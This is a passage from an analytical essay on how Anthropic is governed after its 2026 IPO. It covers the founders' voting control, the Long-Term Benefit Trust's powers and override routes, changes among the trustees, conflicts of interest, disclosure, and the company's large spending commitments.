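| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

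General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders have more than half of the votes on general matters, so they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. This arrangement does not include the separate seat that Anthropic had created to represent investors' views. Amazon and Google each owned more than 13 percent of the company after the offering, Zinner reports, but hold Class N shares, which have no general vote.

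Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, observes that the founders' voting control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. The change is mixed for the trust. An activist investor can no longer win the other three seats and then try to persuade one of the trust's directors. But the trust now faces a single group of founders who vote through one company and run the business every day, instead of investors and founders with separate seats.

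Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If whoever gives that approval refused every candidate, the board could have three directors from the trust and three elected by the founders, an even split, as in October. If the new charter kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, he would again decide any deadlock.

Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. This exemption is meant for companies with a dominant owner. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, says Anthropic used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. According to Zinner, the trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. Amodei therefore has an official place in the process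 of choosing the trustees, who oversee her.

Once most of the co-founders have left and the special share that gives them extra votes is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. If the board still had seven members and the three seats elected by shareholders came up in different years, a hostile buyer with most of the Class A shares would need three annual elections to fill them all, and would still be one seat short of a majority. The trust would matter far more than it does now, because no founder would have the votes to balance or defend it.

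### Who can overrule the trust

A self-perpetuating trust with no outside supervisor could go badly wrong, as the Bishop Estate did, and Anthropic's designers wanted a way to correct it. Morley and colleagues describe three routes for changing the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree to a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors can agree to one, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
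- A large enough majority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

If those terms still apply, the second route closed in February 2026. The third route has drawn the most criticism, because it lets people with a financial interest in Anthropic dismantle a body meant partly to restrain that interest. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" for an experiment that nobody could expect to get right the first time. The required majority rises as the trust's power grows, on the theory that fewer corrections will be needed and more will be at stake.

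The failsafe is reasonable in principle, since without it nobody could remove five trustees who had strayed from the mission and kept re-electing one another. Its danger depends on how large a majority it requires and whose votes count. In early October, loops found no provision in Anthropic's charter that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

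If the override needed three-quarters of the general vote, as votes have been counted since the offering, the other shareholders could not reach that figure without the founders, who hold 50.1 percent. The founders would need only about half of the remaining votes. The trust would then be safe from investors as long as the founders supported it, but much less safe from the founders themselves. If each class of shares had to approve the change separately, the business partners who hold Class N shares might be able to veto it.

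In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, whose Class E shares carry votes on limited matters, side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have gone. On his reading, the trust resembles the board in Klimon's example, whose members chose their own successors but knew that the founder could remove them all.

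There is a good argument for giving employees a formal vote. OpenAI's staff had none in November 2023, yet they undid the board's decision in five days by threatening to leave. A formal vote would let employees object without destroying the company. They also know more about its safety practices than almost anyone outside it. But many employees of a company like Anthropic own ordinary shares or options, so they too may lose money if the trust's directors delay a profitable model. This would make them a less reliable check on a cautious trust than on a careless one.

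The filing also covers what happens if someone not bound by the mission ends up with the Class T shares. In that case, KSL reports, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That protection is weak, since Anthropic created the trust because it thought a legal purpose gave directors too little reason to act on it.

### The trustees since 2023

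Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other four were Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the global health charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supported effective altruism projects; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

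Shah's fellow trustees are now Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the fifth seat in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, and the seat was still vacant when the company filed its final prospectus in November.

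The trust has moved away from people known for work on AI risk or ties to effective altruism, and toward people known for running or advising large institutions. Mowshowitz says it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The S-1 lists four kinds of expertise the trustees are meant to have: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah fit the last three well. Stubbs advises the US government on defense and technology and has written about making AI-assisted research reproducible, but no current trustee has made a career of AI safety, as Christiano had.

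Each appointment can be defended as a response to changed circumstances. The trust's purpose covers AI's effects on everyone, and those effects are now much larger than they were in 2023. When Bernanke joined in July, Daniela Amodei said that AI "may have the most significant economic effects of any technology in modern history". Bernanke also studied how banks fail in financial crises, which is useful experience for someone preparing for rare disasters. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, so judging people may matter more than judging research. Safety specialists are also likely to have worked for an AI company or to want to, so independent ones are harder to find.

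Four new trustees are too few to reveal a bias in how the trust chooses them. In the turnover model, after four appointments to a five-seat board, the spread from chance would be about five times the shift caused by the small bias used earlier. The changes so far look more like adaptation than drift, but the trust lacks a safety specialist. Trustees who can't judge a technical warning themselves will depend on the company or the directors to interpret it.

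The directors they have chosen have a similar mix of skills. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold seats filled by the trust, so the trust directly influences who oversees safety. Neither is an AI researcher. But Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic pointed out when he joined, and drug companies have to decide whether a product is safe enough to release when a lot of money depends on the decision.

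Cuéllar's move from the trust to a job at Anthropic is more worrying than any trustee's profession. A trustee who owns no shares in Anthropic can still hope for a well-paid job there, which could make them slower to confront its leaders. There is no sign that such a hope affected Cuéllar's decisions, and the company may simply have hired someone it had come to respect. But a rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave the trust would remove the temptation and have few drawbacks.

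Stubbs had a much weaker connection to Anthropic. As senior adviser on AI for Harvard's largest faculty, he had helped obtain access to several companies' models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment.

### What outsiders can see and enforce

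loops wanted Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement. The charter mentions the voting agreement, which could in principle tell the trust how to choose some directors. The post pointed out that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let people see who controls it. A company can have good reasons to keep investors' contracts private, but few of them apply to the rules for overriding a public-interest body. Secrecy about those rules also makes it harder for trustees to resist pressure, because nobody outside can tell how secure their position is.

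Anthropic has since disclosed much more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's S-1 came with 33 exhibits. As a public company, Anthropic will also have to keep reporting on its governance, which it did not have to do when the trust began.

Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. Shareholders would have much more reason to sue trustees for neglecting profits than for neglecting safety. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

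The trust's directors will also have to consider Anthropic's spending commitments, which are in contracts the trust did not sign. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A director who wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons would know that the company needed revenue to pay those bills. The offering and a private sale of shares brought in an estimated $117 billion, which should make a delay affordable for now. That money will help less if the delay comes several years from now, after it has been spent, because Anthropic will still have commitments to pay.

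A regular review could show whether the trust makes any difference. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, assesses its progress toward five goals, starting with "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Naming goals makes it easier for outsiders to argue that the company has missed them. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, and the trustees contribute a closing commentary of about two pages. They could instead use their right to ask the company for resources to commission the whole assessment from someone with no ties to Anthropic, then publish how they responded to it.
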